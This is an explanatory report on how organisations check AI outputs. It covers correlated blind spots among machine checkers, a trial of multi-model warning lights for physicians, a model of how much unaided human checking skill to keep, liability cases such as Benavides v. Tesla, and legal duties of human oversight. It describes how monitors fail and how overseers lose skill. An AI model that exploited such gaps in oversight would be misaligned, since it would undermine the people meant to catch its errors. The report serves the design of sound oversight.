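Now suppose half of each checker's misses have a shared cause. For example, two models may have learned from the same outdated medical guideline, so both approve any answer that follows it. Of the 1,000 errors, 50 then get past every such checker, and each checker independently misses another 50 of the remaining 950.

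| Errors missed out of 1,000 | One checker | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Half of each checker's misses have a shared cause | 100 | 53 | 50 |
| All misses are the same | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle row, the second checker removes about half of the remaining errors and the third removes almost none, so adding more would waste money. A checker that is worse on its own but uses different evidence could help much more. If it missed 30% of errors, independently of the first checker, the two together would miss only 30 out of 1,000.

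A shared source can be as damaging as shared training. Even two excellent programs will both approve a discharge note if the hospital record they consult omits the patient's allergy. A court database would have been a better check on the invented cases in *Mata* than ChatGPT was, because the database's contents don't depend on what ChatGPT generated.

Kim and Garg's study of 71 models found that models from different companies don't necessarily make independent errors. *AutoAnalysis* used a second agent from a different model family to audit its results, but warns that the two may still make similar errors.

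A checker can also lose its independence by seeing the other's answer first. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently, and examined 58 cases to see whether it did. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's suggestions in 48% of cases when it had already seen them, compared with 3% when it went first. A physician who shares their diagnoses before asking for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnoses back.

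Adding checkers also produces more false alarms if a flag from any one of them triggers a review. If two independent checkers each wrongly flag 5% of correct outputs, people will have to review almost 10% of the correct outputs. Requiring both to flag an output would cut this to 0.25%, but if each checker misses 10% of errors, the pair would then miss 19% of errors instead of 1%.

To measure how independent two checkers are, an organisation can plant errors and count how many the second checker catches among those the first missed. The planted errors should resemble the system's real errors, or the result may be too optimistic.

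### A warning light from three other models

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested a way of using several models to help physicians decide which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had put serious errors into it for three cases.

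One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's advice. The second group was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and for each case saw a percentage rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating came from averaging three models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit could therefore be anything from slight to substantial. Because the same physicians got both the general accuracy figure and the traffic light, the trial can't show which of them helped. It also had no group working without AI, so the signals may have removed only part of the harm the bad advice caused.

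The test may also have made the traffic light look more accurate than it is, because researchers planted the errors and the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. An error that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from a gap in its knowledge that the other models also have, in which case the light would be green. Averaging the ratings can hide a useful warning too. If two models rate a piece of advice at 90 and the third at 30, the average is 70, although the third may be the only one that detected the problem.

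Even so, this is one of the few remedies supported by a randomised trial. In the 2024 review, showing people the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. A signal from other models might work better because it doesn't depend on the advising AI's own confidence, but nobody has compared the two directly.

### Who should check what?

The evidence supports dividing the work by the kind of error instead of having a person look over everything.

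| Possible error | Who should check | What is left for a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case, a false quotation, a drug the patient is allergic to | Software that looks it up | Flags that the record can't settle |
| A visible abnormality on a familiar kind of scan | A program and a specialist, reading separately | Cases where they disagree |
| A misread decision, a wrong diagnosis, a missing test | A specialist who has formed a view first, with AI suggesting additions | The final judgement |
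| A blind spot in the machine checker | A specialist who examines outputs it approved | All of it |

In the first row, a person who repeats the look-up by hand adds cost and perhaps errors. The third row needs a specialist because no record contains the answer, though AI can still help by suggesting things the specialist forgot. It may be worse at this than you would expect from its diagnostic scores. A checker looking for an omission needs a list of the other diseases it could be, and HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at producing that list.

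If tests on local cases show that the machine is more accurate than the specialist, a disagreement between them should lead to another test or a second specialist instead of an automatic override.

The last row is the easiest to neglect, because a machine checker that fails on an unfamiliar case may approve it. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that produces 2% of its images, and the checking program misses 50% of errors on those images rather than the usual 10%. If errors are equally common on all images, the overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 10.8%, which nobody would notice. Someone has to examine approved images from the new scanner separately, without seeing the program's result, and compare them with what later happened to the patients. The same applies after a change in the law or a software update. The reviewers must still be able to do the task without the machine, and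 they have less reason to practise when the machine checker is good.

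## How much unaided checking ability should an organisation keep?

People also need unaided skill so they can take over when a machine checker breaks down. Gaube and colleagues treat taking over as a separate job from spotting errors while the checker is working. Maintaining this skill costs money, because people have to spend time on work the machine does faster.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) offers a way to work out how much of this ability to keep. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper models an organisation whose staff review work with help from an automated checker that sometimes stops working.

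### Putting a number on skill

The hit rate, or share of errors caught, is a poor measure of skill on its own, because someone who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), also takes account of false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. Someone who flags correct outputs as often as wrong ones has a d′ of zero, whether they flag 5% of everything or 95%.

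*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial program with 1,258 British readers on 600 difficult test cases. The average reader flagged 87.5% of the breasts with cancer and 20.8% of those without, which gives a d′ of about 1.96. The program flagged 88.7% and 12.6%, for a d′ of about 2.36. Most of the program's advantage came from raising fewer false alarms, since the hit rates were almost the same.

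Each source of evidence can be treated as a noisy reading of how suspicious an output looks. When sources are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up. For example, averaging four equally noisy, independent readings halves the noise, which doubles d′ and quadruples its square. If the average British reader and the program were independent, their squares of about 3.9 and 5.6 would add to roughly 9.4, for a combined d′ of about 3.1. In practice they probably miss some of the same cancers, so the real figure would be lower.

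Gan and Gan define capability as the amount training adds to a person's squared d′ when they work without the checker. People with no special training still catch a few errors, and the paper's illustration gives them a squared d′ of 0.25. A reviewer with an unaided d′ of 1.645 has a squared d′ of 2.71, so their capability is 2.71 − 0.25 = 2.46.

### Why a better checker can leave people less able

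Extra skill helps catch fewer additional errors when a good checker already catches most of them. The table applies the model's formula to 1,000 errors, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Automated checker | Caught with capability 2 | Caught with capability 3 | Gain from the extra skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 442 | 563 | About 120 |
| Weaker | 683 | 758 | About 75 |
| Stronger | 996 | 997 | About 1 |

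The extra training costs the same in all three rows. An organisation with the stronger checker gains almost nothing from it until the checker fails, so it has good reason to spend less on training and practice. Gan and Gan simulated the choices of organisations minimising the total cost of errors, training and practice, then made each checker fail after it had worked for a long time.

| Automated checker | Capability kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
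|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Stronger | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the stronger checker, the organisation stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, staff catch barely a fifth of the errors. They start rebuilding their skill at once, so most of the gap closes within ten periods, but many errors may have got through by then.

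These results come from a simulation, not from real organisations. It assumes that 15% of capability fades in each period and that the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, which is a lot for a commercial service. If the checker failed less often, the organisation would have even less reason to keep a reserve.

The result also depends on how many false alarms the organisation tolerates, and it always holds if the tolerated rate is above 2.28%. Under a stricter limit, a reviewer may need a lot of evidence before flagging anything, so skill and a weak checker can make each other more useful. At a 1% limit, this happens when together they catch between 3.9% and 28.5% of errors. The result still holds under a strict limit if the working checker catches at least half of the errors with only the baseline evidence. The result also requires that people add information while the checker is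 working. If they were useful only when it failed, improving the working checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable.

The stronger checker is still worth having. In the simulation, it cut the total cost per period from 1.835 to 0.701, in the model's own units. Over a long run that included failures, the organisation with the stronger checker missed 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weaker checker. During failures, however, the organisation with the stronger checker missed more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

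The long-run averages assume that errors are equally common at all times, but a software update might disable the checker and introduce errors on the same day. On these figures, if errors were about 2.7 times as common during failures and neither organisation changed its plans, both would miss the same number of errors overall.

One solution is to buy the better checker and set a minimum level of unaided skill. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of requiring an organisation to always be able to catch at least half of the errors without the checker. The requirement added no cost with the two less accurate checkers, because organisations using them already kept enough skill. With the strongest checker, it raised the cost by about 15%, to 0.807, still far below the 1.203 for the intermediate checker without the requirement.

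### How large should the reserve be?

Suppose people have to catch 90% of errors without the checker, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. They need

d′ = 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.926

where the two parts are rounded. The square is 8.56, and subtracting the baseline of 0.25 leaves a required capability of 8.31. That is about 3.4 times what the organisation with the intermediate checker kept. If some other source of evidence would still be available, the organisation can subtract its squared d′ as well, provided it is independent.

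Skill may also fade before new training has any effect. Suppose a task requires a capability of 1, 10% of capability fades each period, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps four periods later. Staff who start at exactly 1 will fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 at the next three decisions. To stay at 1 or above, they have to start at

1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

Applying both calculations to the same team gives a starting capability of 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4. That team would catch about 96% of errors on the day the checker failed. A team that caught only 90% that day would catch about 81% by the fourth decision. An organisation that needs 90% throughout therefore needs a test score above 90%.

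The 10% and the four periods are invented, and the real figures could be much smaller. If only 2% faded each period, a starting capability of 1.06 would be enough. The Norwegian colonoscopy study found no significant decline after doctors lost access to AI, so some skills may fade slowly. The reserve can also be smaller if newly trained staff are due to arrive, or if checking by hand during the failure restores skill quickly.

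How long failures last matters as well as how often they happen. Two checkers could each be unavailable 20% of the time, one for a day at a time and the other for months. In the model, long failures make training more valuable once a failure has begun and less valuable while the checker works. An organisation facing long failures may therefore put off training until a failure begins, which is too late to help with the first decisions.

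### Existing rules on minimum practice

Some regulators already require people to practise, although they count hours or cases instead of calculating a reserve.

| US profession | Minimum practice | How to return after falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | 40 hours of supervised shift work |
| Airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Three more with a check pilot, including a simulated engine failure on take-off |
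| Doctors who read mammograms | 960 examinations in 24 months | Up to 240 supervised examinations |

The reactor rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses*, are the most thorough. Operators also have to pass a practical test every year, and their standard training includes rehearsing emergencies such as a loss of coolant, on a simulator if necessary. The rules therefore cover both ordinary work and rare events that operators would not meet on a normal shift.

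Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification*, airline pilots must make the required take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly or an approved simulator. The regulation doesn't specify how much of each landing they must fly by hand, so the number of take-offs and landings is an imperfect measure of unaided practice.

The mammography rule has the same weakness. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards* sets a minimum number of examinations a doctor must interpret, but no separate minimum for those read without AI. A doctor could apparently meet the requirement by reading only mammograms that a program had already marked. In *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences*, 45.8% of respondents said their country had no guideline at all on how many diagnostic mammograms a reader should examine each year.

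The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) requires laboratories to assess cervical smear screeners every six months, but every three months during their first year with a semi-automated device. But the assessment seems to concern how many slides a person may examine in a day, not how well they screen without the device.

### What would an equivalent be for radiologists, lawyers and remote assistants?

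A hospital could require radiologists to read a tenth of their mammograms before seeing the AI's result. A radiologist who reads the American minimum of 960 mammograms in two years would read 96 this way. If 1% of those showed cancer, they would probably see just one case. The rule would help radiologists stay familiar with normal scans but give them very little practice at finding cancer.

Test sets can provide that practice. British screening readers must interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and they also take the tests that Taib and colleagues used. Two sets of 60 cases come out each year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*). Each set contains about 32 breasts with cancer, as many as a reader would find in roughly 3,200 ordinary cases if 1% showed cancer. A hospital could have its radiologists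 take one set a year with AI and another of similar difficulty without it.

Most American states require lawyers to take courses, but attending them doesn't show that a lawyer can recognise a misread decision. A law firm could have each lawyer research one real question a quarter without AI and then compare the result with the AI's. To test its lawyers, the firm could take a sound brief and misstate what one decision held, or remove the controlling case. It would have to use several briefs, because a lawyer might find one planted error by luck.

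Remote assistants for driverless cars need practice at judging traffic from a screen. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the state's 2026 rules set licensing, permitting and training standards for them. A practice rule could add a few hours of ordinary driving each quarter and a test on recorded scenes with known answers, such as school buses with and without their signals on. Two hundred scenes at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes, which would cost little compared with a recall. The test would also need some unfamiliar scenes, because cars tend to request help in those.

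These proposals are untested, and a minimum number of hours or cases is only a guess at what keeps people skilled. Gan and Gan suggest basing the minimum on the share of errors that people have to catch, which requires measuring their skill.

### Measuring the reserve

Real errors are often too rare to use as a test, so organisations can plant known ones. Many airports already do this by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of ordinary bags, because security staff see few real weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how this gives staff frequent feedback and measures how many threats they find. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain staff who find too few of these images, and those staff can't return to screening until they pass a test.

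At the European airport in the study, staff found about 88% of the projected items. But when 51 of them rated 600 of the images, 34% of those images seemed to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener could learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons and still have a high hit rate. Planted legal errors could have the same problem if they were much cruder than the mistakes AI makes.

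To measure false alarms, the test also needs many cases in which the organisation has verified that the answer is correct. Gan and Gan estimate that with 100 errors and 100 correct cases, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. If a reviewer's measured d′ is 1.645, the true value could plausibly be between about 1.15 and 2.14. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that reviewer could be catching between 31% and 69% of errors.

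Most of this uncertainty comes from the correct cases, because the reviewer wrongly flags only about five of them, and chance could easily make that two or nine. Using 400 correct cases reduces the standard error to 0.16. Even the smaller test can tell a reviewer with a squared d′ of 2.71 from one with the 8.56 needed to catch 90% of errors. It can't detect the skill a person loses in one period, which was at most 0.37 for that reviewer in the simulation.

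To measure fading, an organisation has to wait longer between tests or combine results from several people. If the same reviewer had no practice or training for five periods, their capability would fall by about 1.4. For one person, the change between two tests has a standard error of about 1.1, so even that decline could be chance. The average change across ten similar reviewers has a standard error of about 0.36, so the decline would be clear.

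Many official tests are much smaller. *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires Americans who examine cervical smears to take a yearly test of ten slides and score at least 90%. If every slide counts equally, someone who is right only 80% of the time has a 38% chance of passing at the first attempt, and someone who is right 90% of the time has a 26% chance of failing. The first test is therefore a weak basis for judging someone's ability, which the rules partly address with retests and sensible consequences for repeated failure. After two failures, the laboratory has to re-examine the person's slides, and after a third, they must stop work until they have completed 35 hours of education and passed another test.

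Testing the same people with and without the tool, on different cases of equal difficulty, also shows how well they use it. Suppose the reviewer with an unaided square of 2.71 works with a checker whose own square is 6.25. If the two are independent and the reviewer makes full use of the checker, their combined square should be 8.96. If the measured square is only 6.25, the reviewer has gained 3.54 out of a possible 6.25. The shortfall may arise because the two make the same mistakes or because the reviewer defers to the checker when it is wrong. The calculation doesn't show which cause is responsible, but a large gap is a reason to investigate.

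An organisation should also retest the checking program alone on recent cases. The model assumes that everybody has noticed the failure, but a program that has become worse may go on producing confident results. A fall in its d′ would reveal the decline, and the organisation could then start relying on its reserve.

### Alternatives to a human reserve

An organisation may need few people with unaided skill, or none, if it has another way to prevent harm during a failure, such as a backup checker. In the simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker caught 21.5% of errors when that checker failed. If it had kept a separate copy of the weaker checker as a backup, the squares would add to 2.98, and it would catch about 53%. But the backup must make different errors and not depend on the same data or network, or it may fail at the same moment.

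People can also catch more errors during a failure by flagging more outputs. If the organisation let its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, its staff would catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, with no extra training. Catching 90% would then take a capability of 4.26, about half the 8.31 needed at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Someone has to deal with the false alarms this change creates. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong. The change would catch about 29 more errors but add about 1,485 false alarms, or 51 for every extra error caught. By the threshold rule, it makes sense only if a missed error is more than 51 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true of a missed cancer, but not of every error. The organisation also needs enough staff to review every flagged output at a time when they have lost their main tool.

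Another option is to wait until the checker works again or an outside expert can help. A benefits agency can hold back fraud findings for a week, as long as it keeps paying people in the meantime. A law firm can ask the court for more time. A screening clinic can usually delay its reports by a few days, but an emergency department can't wait to check a scan for a possible brain bleed. A hospital might therefore need a large reserve for emergency scans and a small one for screening.

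An organisation can restrict a service without taking the more drastic step of stopping it. Until April 2026, California's motor vehicle department could only suspend or revoke a driverless car company's permit. It can now also limit how many cars operate and where and when they drive, or require a person in the car, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company could plan similar limits for itself, such as keeping cars away from schools when too few trained remote assistants are on duty.

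Taking cars off the road in an orderly way is much safer than having them all stop where they are, as many Waymo cars did in the San Francisco power cut. California now requires companies to report how long a stalled car stayed in a traffic lane, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stalled at once. Those reports should make it easier to decide when a driverless fleet can safely stop and when it needs people who can get it moving again.

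## Who pays for an error, and do legal duties to oversee improve checking?

An organisation that bears only part of the loss from an error may drop a checker worth keeping, as in the first section's invented example. Courts can make the organisation pay more after something goes wrong, and legislators can require it to have a checker.

### Who pays by default?

An injured person can usually seek money by showing that somebody's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury (a negligence claim), or that a defect in a product's design, manufacture or warnings did (a product liability claim). Separately, a court or licensing body can discipline a professional with a fine or suspension, but the person harmed often gets nothing from it.

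| Field | Usual rule in the United States |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The driver is liable for careless driving, and the maker only if a defect contributed |
| Driverless cars | The company is the main target, because there is no driver |
| Medicine | The doctor is liable for care below the accepted standard, and the maker for a defective device |
| Law | The lawyer who signs a filing answers for its contents |
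| Official decisions | Judges are immune from damages, and police and agencies often are, so the victim may bear the loss |

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known test of how to divide the loss arose from a crash on 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot was steering and had limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

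McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. It went straight through a T-junction and hit the SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds of travel at 62 mph. A driver at that speed needs roughly 320 feet to react and stop. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. An attentive driver could easily have prevented the crash, but a driver who relied on that alert could not have stopped in time.

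The case against Tesla was mostly about what the company had allowed before then. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. After them, he often parked, restarted the car's drive mode and turned Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Its manual told owners to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software worked on the two-lane country road where he crashed.

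The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that its marketing encouraged drivers to trust the car too much. McGee testified that he knew he was responsible for driving safely but also expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Judge Beth Bloom wrote before the trial that, because of this expectation, McGee's admission of carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

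In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash by looking away with his foot on the accelerator. It said no car available in 2019 had all three features or could have avoided a crash at that speed. In a brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) added that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards and cause other crashes. It also warned that companies may offer no safety features if offering one makes them liable for not offering more.

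That objection is serious for the third feature but weaker against the other two, because General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. It is less certain that those features would have changed what McGee did. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and that she had no data showing that its name confused drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself, but the same share of a large fleet would be many drivers.

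On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $59 million for Benavides's family and $70 million for Angulo, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of that $129 million was $42.57 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

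Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. One dispute is over how to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times compensatory damages. Bloom used the full $129 million in compensatory damages, while Tesla's supporters say the cap should be based only on Tesla's share.

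| Possible result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict upheld in full | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap applied to Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the size of Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Punitive damages removed | None | $42.6 million |

The court could also order a new trial or clear Tesla altogether. There were no reports of a decision by early December 2026.

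The punitive damages matter a great deal for deterrence. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. Without them, Tesla would have had to pay only its share of the compensation, and refusing the offer would have saved it about $17 million before legal costs.

Most such cases end without a public finding. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in California. A Model S on Autopilot had hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The terms are confidential, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). A confidential settlement can still deter the company that pays it, but other companies learn little from it about what to change.

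### Does the blame fall on the nearest human?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame a human operator who had little control over it. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator in her account absorbs the blame and protects the system and its maker. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

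Elish claims that the nearest person gets the blame and that this person had little control. The Tempe crash fits the claim about blame, since prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber. It fits the claim about control less well, because she could have braked if she had been watching. McGee also had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view. The jury gave him most of the responsibility but still made Tesla pay, so blaming him didn't protect the company. Lawyers who cite invented cases in filings fit the claim about control even less well, because they can look up the citations.

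When there is no driver, the company is much more exposed to liability. Cruise lost its permits and paid penalties after the San Francisco crash, and Waymo has to answer for how its cars behave around school buses, even though a remote agent gave one of the wrong answers. Michigan also paid for its false fraud findings, but only after the people it accused, who had no control over the findings, had borne the loss for years. It is easy to overlook such victims when using a theory about operators.

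The description would fit Avride's safety operators better if anyone blamed them for the crashes in which Avride said they had too little time to react. It would also fit a nurse disciplined for missing sepsis that a monitoring program had failed to flag. Elish's argument is therefore most useful as a warning about jobs that make people responsible without giving them the time or information to intervene. It is less accurate as a prediction of who pays, because injured people have good reason to sue whoever has the most money.

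### When a doctor follows or ignores AI

American courts generally judge a doctor by what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, whether or not a program gave advice. A doctor can be liable for following a wrong suggestion that a careful colleague would have rejected, but is usually not liable for ignoring a correct one if the care still met the accepted standard. Courts have decided few cases about modern AI. In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha looked for decisions about injuries involving software of any kind and found only 51 to analyse.

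Experiments with mock jurors suggest that AI may change what people expect of a doctor. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions of each case differed in what an AI program had found.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
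| Found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| Missed it too | 50% | 64% |

Radiologists are in the weakest legal position when they overrule a correct flag, and they gain little or no protection when the program misses the same thing they do. This gives them a legal reason to accept flags they believe are wrong, which would lead to more unnecessary tests and more automation bias. Telling participants how often the program raised false alarms reduced the 73% to about 49%, so a hospital that knows its program's error rate could defend its radiologists better.

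Reading the scan first without AI may also affect how jurors judge a radiologist. In a later experiment by the same group, about 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result. That fell to about 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI. If real jurors react the same way, a first reading without AI would help protect radiologists in court as well as keep them in practice. But these participants read short summaries online, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors.

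Patients can also sue the maker. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, and the Supreme Court has allowed state-law claims over devices cleared that way. It has blocked most such claims over devices that went through the stricter approval process. Makers often reply that they warned the doctor, who was supposed to make the final decision.

### What insurers cover

Professional liability insurance normally covers a doctor's or lawyer's negligence whatever tool they were using, unless the policy excludes that tool. Some insurers are now adding exclusions for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general business liability policies.

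Insurers worry especially about correlated errors. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one AI fault that caused thousands of claims at once. If insurers withdraw, organisations that use AI bear more of the loss, so they have a stronger reason to check it. But a small organisation may go bankrupt and leave its victims without compensation.

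Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. A policy from Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, can pay for losses if a system's performance falls well below its level at the start of the policy. To price such a policy, the insurer has to measure the system's accuracy. It could also ask how many planted errors the customer's staff catch, but this does not seem to be common.

### Duties to oversee

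The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine, policing and public benefits. Under Article 14, makers must design each system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

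Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone systems include AI for law enforcement, while medical devices are among the products with a later deadline, according to the National Law Review. The duties for those products begin on 2 August 2028. The Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle rules.

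Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a face-recognition match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police where they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule would not have helped Angela Lipps if both people had only compared faces, as the Fargo detective did.

California's SB 1120 has applied to health insurers since January 2025. If an insurer uses AI to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional can deny, delay or reduce the treatment, and that person must be competent in the clinical issues involved.

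A qualified person can still approve decisions without checking them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a simple matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine care. The California law doesn't set a minimum time per case, and if it did, reviewers might just wait out the time without checking the case.

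### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made entirely by machine, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green's argument goes roughly like this:

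1. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong and to correct it.
2. Experiments show that people often can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy badly.
3. The policies therefore often fail to provide the protection they promise.
4. Governments can nevertheless point to the human overseer to justify using a flawed algorithm, and to shift blame when it fails.

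Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Green also proposes that the public should then be able to review the agency's case.

The experiments on doctors and judges give the second premise a lot of support, but it does not hold everywhere. In Dane County, judges generally did better than the risk score would have done alone. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power to intervene, enough information, enough self-control and the right intentions. Green could accept this, since he asks agencies to prove that their oversight works. But if they are right, an oversight arrangement that fails may only need redesigning.

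In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people in automated systems do more than correct errors. An official can explain a decision, treat the person affected with respect or slow the process down. Someone accused of benefit fraud may reasonably want to talk to a human even if that human is no better at spotting errors. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but legislators who give them should not also rely on that person to catch errors.

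A third reply is that a weak duty may be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when a person was involved, though this may be because staff were given different cases. No study seems to have compared how many errors people caught before and after a legal duty to oversee took effect. The best answer for now is that such duties put a person in the process and give victims a rule to enforce, but there is little evidence that they help people catch more errors.

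### Does any rule test the checker?

The AI Act requires the people who oversee AI to be competent but sets no test score or date for retesting, and California relies largely on a professional licence. California's SB 1120 requires insurers to review the AI tool's performance periodically, but not the performance of the people who check the tool. Reactor operators, by contrast, have to pass a practical test every year. No general AI oversight law appears to require checkers to show, at regular intervals, how many errors they catch without the tool.

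Legislators could require organisations to plant known errors and report the share their staff find. Green's proposal is similar, but it relies on a single test before launch, which would miss a later loss of skill and new faults from software updates.

Liability can also discourage an organisation from voluntarily testing how well its staff catch errors. If a hospital discovers that its radiologists miss half of the planted errors and does nothing, a patient's lawyer may use that result against it, as the plaintiffs used Tesla's record of McGee's 23 strikeouts. A hospital that never runs the test has no such record, but it would lose that advantage if everyone had to test. Legislators could also limit the use of test results in lawsuits, provided the organisation acted on them. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid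 a penalty.
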